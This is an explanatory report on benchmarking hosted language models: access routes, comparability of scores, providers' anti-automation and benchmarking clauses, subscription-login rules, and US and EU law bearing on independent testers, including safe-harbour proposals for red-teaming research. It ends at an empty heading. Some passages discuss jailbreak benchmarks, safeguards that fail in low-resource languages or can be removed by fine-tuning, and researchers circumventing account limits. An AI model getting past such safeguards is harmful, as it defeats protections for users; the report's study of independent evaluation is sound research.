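# Terms of service and access barriers in the evaluation of hosted language models

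## How hosted models are reached, and what a shared benchmark needs

The developer of an open-weight large language model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers. Its users send text over the internet and get text back, but they don't receive the weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on hosted models.

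A shared benchmark is a set of test items and scoring rules that many groups use to compare models. Anyone with the hardware can run one on an open-weight model, but a hosted model can usually be tested only on machines controlled by the company whose product is being tested. That company writes the contract, sets the prices, decides whether programs may connect, and keeps or deletes the questions it receives. These decisions limit who can test the model and how, and they affect whether different teams' scores are comparable.

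### One question, several routes

A tester might want to know whether a hosted model picks the right answer to a single question from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions with four possible answers each.

Most testers would use the API, which lets a program send prompts to a model and receive answers. Providers usually charge by volume. OpenAI, for example, charges by the token (a word or piece of a word) and bills API use separately from ChatGPT subscriptions, as its *How can I move my ChatGPT subscription to the API?* explains. The tester also needs a harness, software that sends test items to the model, manages its context and tools, and records its answers. The harness puts each question in a template, which may tell the model to end its answer with a single letter, and attaches settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A token limit caps the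 length of the answer, and on many models another setting controls how much the model reasons before answering.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into layers. In a plain API request, the model gets no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) unless the tester writes one, and no tools unless the tester switches them on. The reply comes back as raw text. The measurement is fairly clean but not fully controlled, because the provider's servers still route the request and process it in batches with other customers' requests. Partly for that reason, the same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero.

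Now the tester pastes the same question into the chat interface, the website or app in which a person types to the model. Much more can happen on the way:

- The provider knows the account, its subscription plan and any experimental group it has put the account in, and can choose a model accordingly. On a help page, OpenAI lists different models and thinking levels for different ChatGPT plans, and notes that ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.
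- A system prompt goes in ahead of the question. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions it uses in other chats.
- The user's custom instructions, earlier conversations and stored memories may join the prompt.
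- The model may search the web. On a science question this can turn a test of knowledge into a test of looking things up, and the search may even turn up the benchmark's own answer.
- The provider picks the temperature and the other defaults, and may filter or reformat the reply before the tester sees it.

A third route is a coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which customers can often use under a monthly subscription. The tool adds its own instructions to the question, lets the model run commands and read files, and feeds each result back until the model stops. The tool is itself a harness written by the provider, so a score from this route measures the model and the tool together.

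Wang and colleagues use the term access surface for the route by which a tester reaches a model, and they found that benchmark results can differ between the API and the chat interface. Any such comparison is difficult because providers do not generally reveal which checkpoint (saved version of the weights) produced a chat reply, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the same name in the app and in the API refers to the same model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the related complaint that audits mostly examine either the bare model or the finished product as a black box and overlook the components in between.

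Testers who run an open-weight model themselves avoid most of these unknowns. They choose the exact weights, write the whole prompt, set every parameter, and can run the same files again in five years. They also don't risk losing an account or have to send their questions to a model provider.

Running a model on one's own hardware costs money, though, and the installation can make the model perform worse without anyone noticing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, lists the usual causes: quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory), bugs in the software that runs the model, and errors in the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. It recommends running a few items first and comparing the results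 with scores published by the developer or others.

Many testers rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running it on their own hardware, which brings back some of the unknowns. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, with everything else held constant. Scores differed by host for every model. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. In one case the reasoning setting got lost between an intermediary and the host, so three supposedly different levels of effort performed the same. The tester could at least try another host, which isn't possible when a model has only one provider.

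### Shared tasks and leaderboards

Researchers organise comparisons in two main forms. One is the shared task, a competition in which all teams work on the same problem and the organisers score them on the same test data. Typically the organisers first publish practice items with answers, which teams use to build and tune their systems. On a set date they release the test items without answers. Each team runs its system on these items and submits the outputs by a deadline, and the organisers score every submission against the withheld answers with the same script. They then publish a ranking, and the teams write up their methods.

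A standing leaderboard has no deadline, and its maintainers add models as companies release them, usually running the tests themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, describes its procedure in its *Official Testing Policy*. For each new model, the staff write a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, then run the items with open-source code. They publish the outputs, costs and individual task scores from the public items. On its newest benchmark, the foundation may use two harnesses, one neutral between providers and one that relies on a provider's own features for managing long contexts. It reports their results separately.

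Outside teams can also ask the foundation to verify a system they have built. They submit a notebook of code, and the staff swap in items the team has not seen and run it in under twelve hours. If the code calls a hosted model, the API must be publicly and commercially available so that the foundation can sign up for it too.

Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a hub of benchmark results that includes both its own runs and scores from official leaderboards and other primary sources. Its own runs use consistent, documented settings. Combining the two gives readers wider coverage, but they have to check whether a score comes from Epoch AI's runs or from another source.

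A high score may reflect memory if the questions, the answers or close variants appeared in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. A model that can browse during the test may also find the answers online. To reduce these risks, organisers keep some items in a private test set, which they never publish. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an evaluation programme on this principle, initially for models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

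Test questions are harder to keep private with a hosted model, because they must be sent to the provider. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore divides its items into three sets. The public set is open to everyone. The foundation sends the semi-private set to commercial APIs under agreements that the provider will not retain the data, and calls it semi-private because it accepts that some of the set may leak over time. It uses the private set to score the prize competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to that set.

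### When two scores are comparable

A benchmark score depends on the whole test setup as well as the model, so two scores can be compared only if the setups are the same or the reader knows how they differ. Agreement on how to manage this is recent. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

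A shared benchmark first needs every model to be tested on the same items, and one benchmark name can cover several sets of questions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH" that came from MATH-500, a smaller set within the MATH family. Evaluators also leave items out for practical reasons. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure trouble led OpenAI to test its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

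The reader also needs to know which system a model name refers to. The API names that Wang and colleagues tested include "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which carries a date, and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which, judging by its wording, refers to whatever version is current. A score under the second kind of name is hard to interpret a year later unless someone recorded the test date. For an open-weight model, the hosting company is part of the system too.

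Epoch AI compared four widely used pieces of software for running GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompt templates and default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These differences may not matter much on that benchmark. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures on one open-weight model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a test of 198 questions, where a score near 77% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The harness matters far more when the model has to act over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

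Models need not all get identical settings. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the gap between their scores then partly reflects the prompt. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring should always be comparable, but that the way models generate answers may vary if the aim is to find out the best each can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly says that a controlled comparison should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either one shared harness or a set of standard ones chosen in advance, while a test of each system under its own best setup should be labelled as such. OpenAI's example of a suitable shared harness is its own Codex, which is open source but not neutral. Epoch AI warns that evaluators who tailor the harness to each model may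 end up tuning it to the test.

Scoring is the condition that a tester controls most fully, whatever the provider does. It can be as simple as searching for the final letter in the reply, or it can involve running a test suite on the model's code. For free-form answers, evaluators often have a second language model grade the first, and the choice of grader can noticeably change the result. A team that collects answers from a website can use the same scoring script as everyone else once it has stripped out the formatting and citations.

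Finally, another team must be able to repeat the run, which requires a record of the model version, the provider, the code and every setting, preferably with full logs of prompts and replies. Such records are rare. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results and checked whether each reported the minimum needed to rerun the test, which for ordinary benchmarks they took to be just the temperature and the token limit. At least one required field was missing in 96.5% of cases. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so most results can't be checked against anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold makes no allowance for chance, so some of those disagreements are probably noise, but the missing settings make it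 hard to tell which.

Even a perfect record does not help a team that cannot access the model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) list computing power, model access, test data, software and funding among the things an evaluation depends on, along with the agreements that keep them available. They treat the ability to rerun a test as part of an evaluator's independence. A researcher who depends on a provider's free API credits can rerun a test only until the credits expire.

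The main barriers to testing hosted models each put one or more of these conditions at risk:

- Contract terms may forbid the use of a service by script or bot. A second team may then have no permitted way to repeat a run that the first team automated.
- Where a model has no API, testers have only the chat interface, and they lose control of the settings and often sight of them.
- High prices lead teams to test on fewer items or to run each item once, and they stop poorer teams from repeating the work.
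- A restricted release, open only to customers the provider has chosen, leaves outsiders unable to repeat the run or check which system produced the score.
- If a provider retains the prompts it receives, private items may not stay private. Organisers who withhold them for that reason end up scoring hosted and open-weight models on different items.
- Safety filters may block a question or pass it to another model, so the system that answers is no longer the one named in the results. A refusal also leaves the scorer to decide whether it counts as a wrong answer.

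## What the terms of service forbid

An anti-automation clause is a contract term that forbids using a service, or extracting its output, by script, bot or other program. OpenAI and Anthropic both include one in the terms for their chat apps. Under such a clause, a tester who can't use or afford the API may not use a program to enter prompts in the chat app instead.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Which contract applies depends on how a person accesses the model as well as who they are. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals. A separate agreement covers the API and the business versions of ChatGPT. A doctoral student with both a personal ChatGPT subscription and an API key has therefore accepted two contracts with different rules on automation.

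Under OpenAI's terms for individuals, users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", where Output means whatever the service returns. The clause has no exception for research or small quantities. The same ban appears in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and in the teachers' terms among its *Education terms*. A tester can't infer permission from others doing this and keeping their accounts, because OpenAI reserves the right to enforce a term later.

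The clause was longer in March 2023, when one set of terms covered both ChatGPT and the API (OpenAI, 2023). It banned "any automated or programmatic method" of extracting data or output, "except as permitted through the API", and gave scraping and web harvesting as examples. Without the exception, the ban would have covered ordinary API use. The API now has its own contract, so the terms for individuals no longer need the exception.

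The removal changes very little for an individual user. A script that collects answers from the ChatGPT website still breaks the rules, as it did in 2023, and the user can still buy API access and automate through that. But the terms that a ChatGPT user accepts no longer include the permission, so someone who reads only those terms could conclude that OpenAI forbids all automation. The terms also no longer include the examples, which makes it harder to tell what counts as extraction.

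The business contract has also changed. OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbade customers to extract data "other than as permitted through the APIs". The Services Agreement has since replaced them, and its May 2025 version has "through the Services" instead. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a further version that took effect on January 1, 2026. Both wordings allow a normal benchmark run through the API. For anything else, the newer wording is circular, because it lets customers extract whatever the services let them extract. Using an export button is presumably allowed, but it is unclear whether a company with ChatGPT Enterprise may run a script in the chat window.

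Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) date from October 8, 2025, and were still in place on October 21, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic consumer terms*. Users may not access the services by "automated or non-human means", such as a bot or a script, unless they have an Anthropic API key or the company's explicit permission. Because the ban covers access, rather than extraction as OpenAI's does, a script that types a question into Claude's website breaks Anthropic's rule even if nobody saves the answer.

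Anthropic's exception for API keys is partly left over from an older version of its terms for British consumers. That version covered individuals' API keys in the same contract as the website, so Anthropic needed the exception for the same reason OpenAI did in 2023. A separate commercial contract now governs Anthropic's API keys. OpenAI has dropped the wording that Anthropic kept, so the two companies' clauses look more different than they are.

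### xAI, Google and DeepSeek

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded to develop the Grok chatbot, added its ban in 2025. In February of that year, xAI's *Terms of Service* for consumers forbade copying and reverse engineering the service, but the list item did not mention bots. By June xAI had added "using bots to access" the service, and xAI still had those words in its April 2026 version.

Then on October 27, 2026, the company, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence or SpaceXSI, removed the detailed list from its consumer terms. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) now refer users to a separate Acceptable Use Policy, so testers of Grok have to check two documents and, ideally, keep dated copies of both.

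*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. All five had some rule against "platform abuse", a category that often included breaching guardrails and getting round bans. The published comparison had no separate category for automated access, so it doesn't show whether Google or DeepSeek has a clause like OpenAI's.

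A particular clause in a provider's terms can be hard to find. Google has one set of terms for the Gemini API, another for its APIs in general, and a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and Davidson and colleagues found it difficult to work out which applied to what. They describe DeepSeek's rules as a fairly unorganised, high-level list. A short list leaves testers guessing how the company would classify a few thousand automated prompts, even though it may look permissive. Testers can often avoid the question with DeepSeek, because the company has released the weights of many of its models and anyone can run those models elsewhere.

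### Four other clauses

Providers often list the anti-automation clause with other bans that affect testing. A tester can break most of these other bans without using a script. The table compares the two consumer contracts with xAI's *Terms of Service* for business and API customers (version of May 12, 2026).

| What the clause restricts | OpenAI, individuals | Anthropic, consumers | xAI, businesses |
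| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation | No automatic extraction of output | No bots or scripts without an API key or explicit permission | API use allowed; no scraping of user content |
| Competing products | No use of output to develop competing models | No use of the service to develop competing products or to train AI models | No use of the service to help develop similar products; no training on output |
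| Reverse engineering | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Getting round limits | No circumventing rate limits or safety measures | No bypassing protective measures | No circumventing account limits |
| Benchmarking | No such clause | No such clause | No use of tools to benchmark the services |

Scoring a model's answers doesn't train anything, so an ordinary benchmark run doesn't break a ban on building competing models. A team in a shared task might break it, though, by tuning its own system on a hosted model's answers. Even without such tuning, an AI company that tests a rival's model to see how far its own has to improve is arguably using the rival's service to develop a competing product. Davidson and colleagues say that benchmarking by companies that build AI systems may be difficult to fit within the terms.

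OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering covers attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models. A tester has good reason to look for these components, because they help explain what a chatbot's score means. The ban could be read broadly enough to cover asking the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, or comparing replies to find out whether the app and the API run the same model. The wording also allows a narrower reading, which covers only technical attempts to reconstruct the software or the model.

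The clause on limits covers both how many prompts testers send and what the prompts contain. Testers who use up their message allowance and continue the next day respect the rate limit, but if they open a second account to keep going, they are probably circumventing it. OpenAI's version also forbids bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Running a jailbreak benchmark, which consists of prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, can therefore break the clause even if testers send only one prompt a day.

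### Bans on benchmarking

Some software companies forbid customers to publish benchmark results without consent. Database specialists call this ban a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s he published tests in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle added the ban to its licence in response.

Among these language-model contracts, xAI's business agreement of May 2026 has the closest thing to a DeWitt clause. Customers could not use any tools "to probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". This was in one way stricter than a DeWitt clause, since it banned running a benchmark and not just publishing the results, and it made no provision for asking permission. The other verbs come from security testing, so xAI may have been thinking of intrusion tests or of customers who load its servers to measure their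 speed. Read literally, though, the ban covered evaluation harnesses, and a cautious university lawyer would have told a research group not to run the test. The same agreement let xAI use de-identified customer data for its own benchmarking.

The ban no longer appears in the main text of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses, dated October 27. Instead of listing the forbidden uses, the terms now make the Acceptable Use Policy part of the contract. A customer can't tell from the terms alone whether benchmarking is allowed.

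OpenAI does not list a ban on benchmarks among its restrictions for individuals or businesses. However, under the heading "No Publicity" in the Services Agreement, OpenAI and the customer each promise not to put the other's name or logo on their "websites, media, or marketing materials" without written permission. Read literally, this would cover a university's web page that ranks OpenAI's models by score. OpenAI probably doesn't want that reading, since the heading suggests the clause is meant for advertising and the company publishes advice for outside evaluators.

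Testers can also reach some hosted models through cloud companies, including Claude, which is available through Amazon and Google. Amazon Web Services has used a milder benchmark clause in its general service terms. Customers may publish results if they include everything needed to repeat the test, and Amazon may benchmark the customer's products in return. The first condition would help readers of a shared benchmark, because few published scores come with their settings.

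### Five hundred questions in a chat window

Suppose a research group wants a chatbot's answers to 500 questions and the model is available only in an app.

The safest method is for a person to paste in each question and copy out each answer. This is neither automatic extraction under OpenAI's terms nor access by non-human means under Anthropic's. It might still violate Anthropic's separate ban on harvesting data, since the company doesn't define "harvest" and a person can gather data systematically without a script. A group is more likely to break the terms by sharing an account, which both companies forbid. Five students who take turns on one subscription break the contract even if they type every word themselves.

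A browser extension could send the questions instead. Anthropic's terms rule this out, because a script is accessing the service. The versions of xAI's consumer terms that banned bots probably did too. Under OpenAI's terms, it depends on how the group collects the answers. If the extension saves them to a file, that is programmatic extraction. If the extension only types the questions and a person copies each answer by hand, then on a literal reading the group has automated the input but not the extraction. It is unclear whether OpenAI would accept that distinction, or whether it would let the group run the extension and then download all the conversations with OpenAI's own export function.

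An AI agent that operates the browser is in roughly the same position as the extension. Anthropic's clause applies because the agent is non-human, even if it moves the mouse and reads the screen as a person would. Copying 500 answers into a spreadsheet is automatic extraction under OpenAI's clause. The group can't shift responsibility to the agent. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, and Anthropic and SpaceXSI have similar rules.

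It is unclear whether the terms forbid using a browser agent that the provider itself sells. Anthropic's exception requires explicit permission, and selling a general browsing tool may not count as permission to use it on Claude's own website.

### Subscription logins

The group could also skip the browser and connect its own harness to a monthly subscription. When someone logs in to a coding tool such as Claude Code, the provider issues an OAuth token, a credential that lets the program use the account without the password. Other programs can use the same token if the provider's servers accept it.

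In February 2026 Anthropic stopped accepting these OAuth tokens from third-party agents such as OpenClaw, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026). Subscribers had been paying about a tenth of the API price per token of text. Anthropic also updated its written rules that month. As quoted by Moltis, a third-party tool whose developers chose not to support the login, the new rules barred subscribers from using their credentials "in any other product, tool, or service — including the Agent SDK", Anthropic's kit for building agents. This plainly ruled out using them in a researcher's private harness.

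The rule has since become less clear. Vexa's *Model credentials licensing*, the documentation of another outside product, gives the text as of July 9, 2026. Under that text, subscription login now supports "ordinary use of Claude Code and other native Anthropic applications", while developers who build products or services should use an API key. The current version of Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* makes the same distinction and no longer contains the flat ban on using the credentials in any other tool.

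Parts of the current rule are easy to apply. People may sign in to the unmodified Claude Code program with their own subscription. Outside developers may not build Claude login into their own applications or send other people's requests through subscription accounts. The organisers of a shared task would probably break this ban if they gave every team a harness with a Claude login built in.

A single researcher who runs a private harness on a personal subscription is harder to classify, because the harness is not obviously a product or service. On the same page, Anthropic states that its advertised usage limits assume "ordinary, individual usage of Claude Code and the Agent SDK", which suggests that some individual use of the SDK is acceptable. But the consumer terms still forbid scripts without explicit permission. A remark about usage limits may not count as explicit permission, and several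 thousand test questions in a weekend may not be ordinary use. Anthropic refers customers with questions about permitted logins to its sales team and reserves the right to enforce the rules without notice. A researcher who needs certainty would need to get a written answer or pay for the API.

OpenAI, by contrast, left its subscriptions open to third-party agents in February, TBPN Digest reported. Its service terms now include "Sign in with ChatGPT", which developers can use to let users connect their ChatGPT accounts, and some of their features, to other tools. Some outside tools may therefore use the login, but it is unclear whether a benchmark harness may save thousands of answers that way, because the terms for individuals ban automatic extraction and make no exception for it.

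### The providers' reasons

The contracts seldom include a reason for the ban on automation. The surrounding clauses and the dispute over logins suggest four: abuse, server load, unpaid use and the copying of models. Some of these reasons apply much more than others to a benchmark run of a few thousand prompts.

Preventing abuse is the weakest reason to forbid scripted evaluations. Scripts let one person produce spam or run scams on a large scale, and Anthropic lists spamming and denial-of-service attacks among the things users must not do. Running a set of science questions by script does no such harm. But a safety benchmark may consist of hundreds of requests for dangerous help, which look to the provider like the abuse the rules are meant to stop.

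Server load is also a weak reason at this scale. Davidson and colleagues quote a January 2026 figure from OpenAI that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. A run of 3,000 short prompts is about one prompt for every 77,000 of those people. Load would matter more for a few thousand coding tasks that each keep an agent running for an hour. Providers also set subscription limits on the assumption that most customers won't use their full allowance, and scripts tend to use all of it. CCM Design Engineer's *Max Claude Max OAuth for Safe Agentic Coding*, a user's guide, quotes an unattributed statement that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

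The concern about unpaid use applies most directly. At the tenfold difference that TBPN Digest reported, a run that costs $1,000 through the API would use about $100 worth of subscription. The provider can fairly object that the tester is taking a discount meant for someone else. That objection is much weaker when the model has no API, because the provider has no full-price version to sell and the tester can only test the model through the app.

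Preventing copying is the reason for restrictions that companies explain most fully in their contracts. OpenAI's *Business Terms* mentioned "model extraction or stealing attacks", and xAI forbade customers to distil its models, meaning to train another model to imitate them. A few thousand long worked solutions would be of some use for distillation, though the same number of single-letter answers would be of almost none. Publishing full logs of prompts and replies makes a benchmark easier to check, but it also lets anyone, not just the tester, train a model on them.

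Preventing copying can't be the main reason for closing the app to scripts, however, because someone who wants to copy can collect the same kind of text faster through the API. The API adds a charge for every request and a limit on how quickly requests arrive. Payment and capacity therefore better explain why scripts are forbidden in the chat window but allowed through the API, though capacity hardly matters for a benchmark of ordinary size.

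## Whether researchers may test anyway

A researcher who runs a script in a chat window when the provider's terms forbid it risks losing the account. The provider could also sue for breach of contract, and in some circumstances the researcher might break hacking or copyright law. Suspension is the most likely outcome because the provider can impose it immediately, without going to court.

### Suspension and breach of contract

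In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) draw on their own experience and that of colleagues who test AI systems. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended researchers most often. The paper withholds most details to protect the people involved, but it describes an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

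Nobody can work out a suspension rate from this, because the authors don't count the researchers who tested the same products and kept their accounts. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely. The research they have in mind consists mostly of attempts to make models misbehave, which a provider's filters are built to catch. A team that asks chemistry questions by script may attract less attention, or it may set off a different filter for bots.

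Losing an account can still do a lot of damage, because researchers often need it for other work. A team in a shared task that loses access halfway through the test set may have no other way to get the remaining answers. Of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed in early 2024, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process.

A lawsuit for breach of contract is less likely. In American and English law, a company that sues over a breach generally has to prove a loss to recover more than nominal damages, and 500 extra questions cost a provider very little. A provider would have a better claim against someone who ran thousands of long coding tasks on a flat-rate subscription, since it could use the API price to show its loss. Companies do threaten to recover losses, as Midjourney did in its terms of December 2023, which warned users whose knowing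 copyright infringement cost it money that it would "come find You and collect that money from You". But the legal threats against academics that Longpre and colleagues cite concerned computer security and social media research.

### Hacking law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It also allows civil lawsuits. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, running a benchmark script that broke those terms could be a federal crime.

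The Supreme Court made that reading much harder to defend in *Van Buren v. United States*, decided on June 3, 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his access by using the database for a forbidden purpose, because he was allowed into it. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) describes the ruling as the Court's first interpretation of the statute. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government's reading would have made liability depend on terms of service and other contractual policies on computer use.

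Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion compares access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier, such as a password. EFF, a digital-rights group, thinks the rest of the opinion makes it hard for a company to close the gate by wording its terms cleverly.

In March 2020, a federal trial court, the US District Court for the District of Columbia, considered the question for academic researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to post fictitious job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether the sites' ranking algorithms discriminated by race or gender. The sites' terms forbade false information. Judge John Bates held that breaking such terms on a consumer website is not a crime under the Computer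 Fraud and Abuse Act. He reasoned that people get no fair warning from long, changeable terms they seldom read, and that a broader reading of the Act would let website owners decide what counts as a crime. He also applied the rule that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

The judge noted that breaking the terms may still have civil consequences under other laws, and his ruling doesn't bind other courts. *Sandvig v. Barr*, a page by the ACLU of DC, which sided with the researchers, calls the ruling "just one judge's opinion".

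Chatbots usually sit behind a login, which is a gate in the Supreme Court's sense. A researcher with a valid account has been let through, so running a script looks like a breach of contract rather than hacking. That changes once the provider suspends the account. In a case brought by Facebook, an appeals court wrote that a person can violate the Act when permission "has been revoked explicitly", and the US District Court for the District of Columbia has quoted that decision. Opening a second account to finish an interrupted run may therefore be a much bigger legal risk than running the original script.

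The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This helps people who look for security flaws, but running a school mathematics benchmark isn't security research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from accusing researchers of hacking in a civil case. Longpre and colleagues recount that OpenAI sought to have *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's investigation of the model amounted to hacking.

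### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the 2024 round, researchers requested one for "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, meaning studies of outputs that are biased, sexually explicit or infringing. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), they argued that Section 1201 kept them from getting past safeguards such as account authentication. Opponents replied that the request was too broad and premature, and that the researchers had not shown which measures they would need to circumvent.

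The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these requests, supported an exemption. It thought the section did not apply to most of the proposed research, but that certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also accepted academics' statements that the section had a "chilling effect" on their work.

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress accepted her advice. She agreed that the research was important but thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption from copyright law would not remove them. She was largely right about benchmarking, because ordinary test questions don't bypass any access controls and no copyright exemption would oblige a provider to reopen an account. Researchers who write jailbreak prompts still face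 the uncertainty that the telecommunications agency described, at least until the next round in 2027.

### Data access in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data held by very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services individually once they pass 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot comes under these rules only if the Commission designates it or a service that includes it.

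Designation would do little for a shared benchmark anyway. Researchers must be studying systemic risks in the EU and must show that their request is "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes of their research" (quoted in Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The company may propose other data instead. The right mainly covers records the company already has, such as logs, and it is doubtful that researchers could also use it to send a model thousands of new questions by script. Kalkar and colleagues use the Act as a model for future rules on AI evaluators.

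### The argument for a safe harbour

Many software companies promise not to sue people who look for security flaws and report them under agreed rules. Security researchers call this a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to extend it to research on how models behave, and to add a second promise about accounts.

Under the legal promise, the company would treat the research as authorised under hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any of its own terms that would prevent the research. Under the technical promise, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal against suspensions and reinstate people it had suspended wrongly. Researchers would have to protect privacy, avoid disrupting services and usually keep a vulnerability confidential for up to 90 days after reporting it. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed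 an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

The argument starts from the need for outside testing. Independent researchers had found, for example, that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove them through providers' own fine-tuning services. No company had published evaluations of its safeguards that others could reproduce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call assessments by outsiders who see only the public product valuable but insufficient. They are right about a company's internal practices, which nobody can inspect by prompting its chatbot. But prompting is the natural way to find out how the chatbot answers the public, and other teams can repeat the tests.

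It is harder to show that the terms deter this work. Longpre et al. rely on informal discussions with colleagues, who described waiting for somebody else to go first, choosing milder tests and sharing results only with close contacts. The many published attacks on hosted models in their bibliography don't rule out deterrence, because those papers come from people who went ahead. Longpre et al. admit that their own sample also leaves out researchers who gave up. They observe that much of this research used Meta's Llama models, which a tester can run locally without risking an account. That fits their argument, but researchers may also have chosen Llama because it lets them study a model's internals. The terms probably deter some testing, but nobody has measured how much.

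Some companies already run researcher access programmes, which may offer free credits or deeper access than the public gets. Screening applicants is a sensible way to keep out people with bad intentions, but Longpre and colleagues object that it lets companies choose who evaluates them. Applicants may never hear back, and the authors report "a strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helps. That impression is weak evidence of favouritism, and they acknowledge that backlogs may explain some of the silence. But their objection doesn't depend on favouritism, because even a well-run programme lets a company turn away its critics.

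One proposal is for universities or other trusted bodies to approve their own researchers, give them access through the institution's API keys and answer for any misuse. Meta has used the University of Michigan as this kind of intermediary for social media data. The proposal's authors acknowledge that a company could pick only a few partners and leave out those critical of it.

The remaining dispute is about abuse of these promises. Someone who wants help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and a company that has promised not to suspend researchers may hesitate to act. This objection is weak against the legal promise because protection depends on what the person actually did. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules could not rely on it in court. The technical promise is harder to defend because the provider has to decide whether to block an account before it knows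 who is behind it. Longpre and colleagues suggest approval in advance or an appeal afterwards. An appeal might be enough for a long research project, but it would do little for a shared-task team that has a week to submit its answers and wins its appeal a month later.

A broad promise could also leave nobody liable when a careless tester causes harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" that avoid this gap in liability and protect only auditors who follow established best practice. An established audit firm can meet such conditions more easily than a doctoral student can. No company's promise can protect a researcher from prosecution, for instance for generating images that are illegal to possess.

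### Whether it would cover ordinary benchmarking

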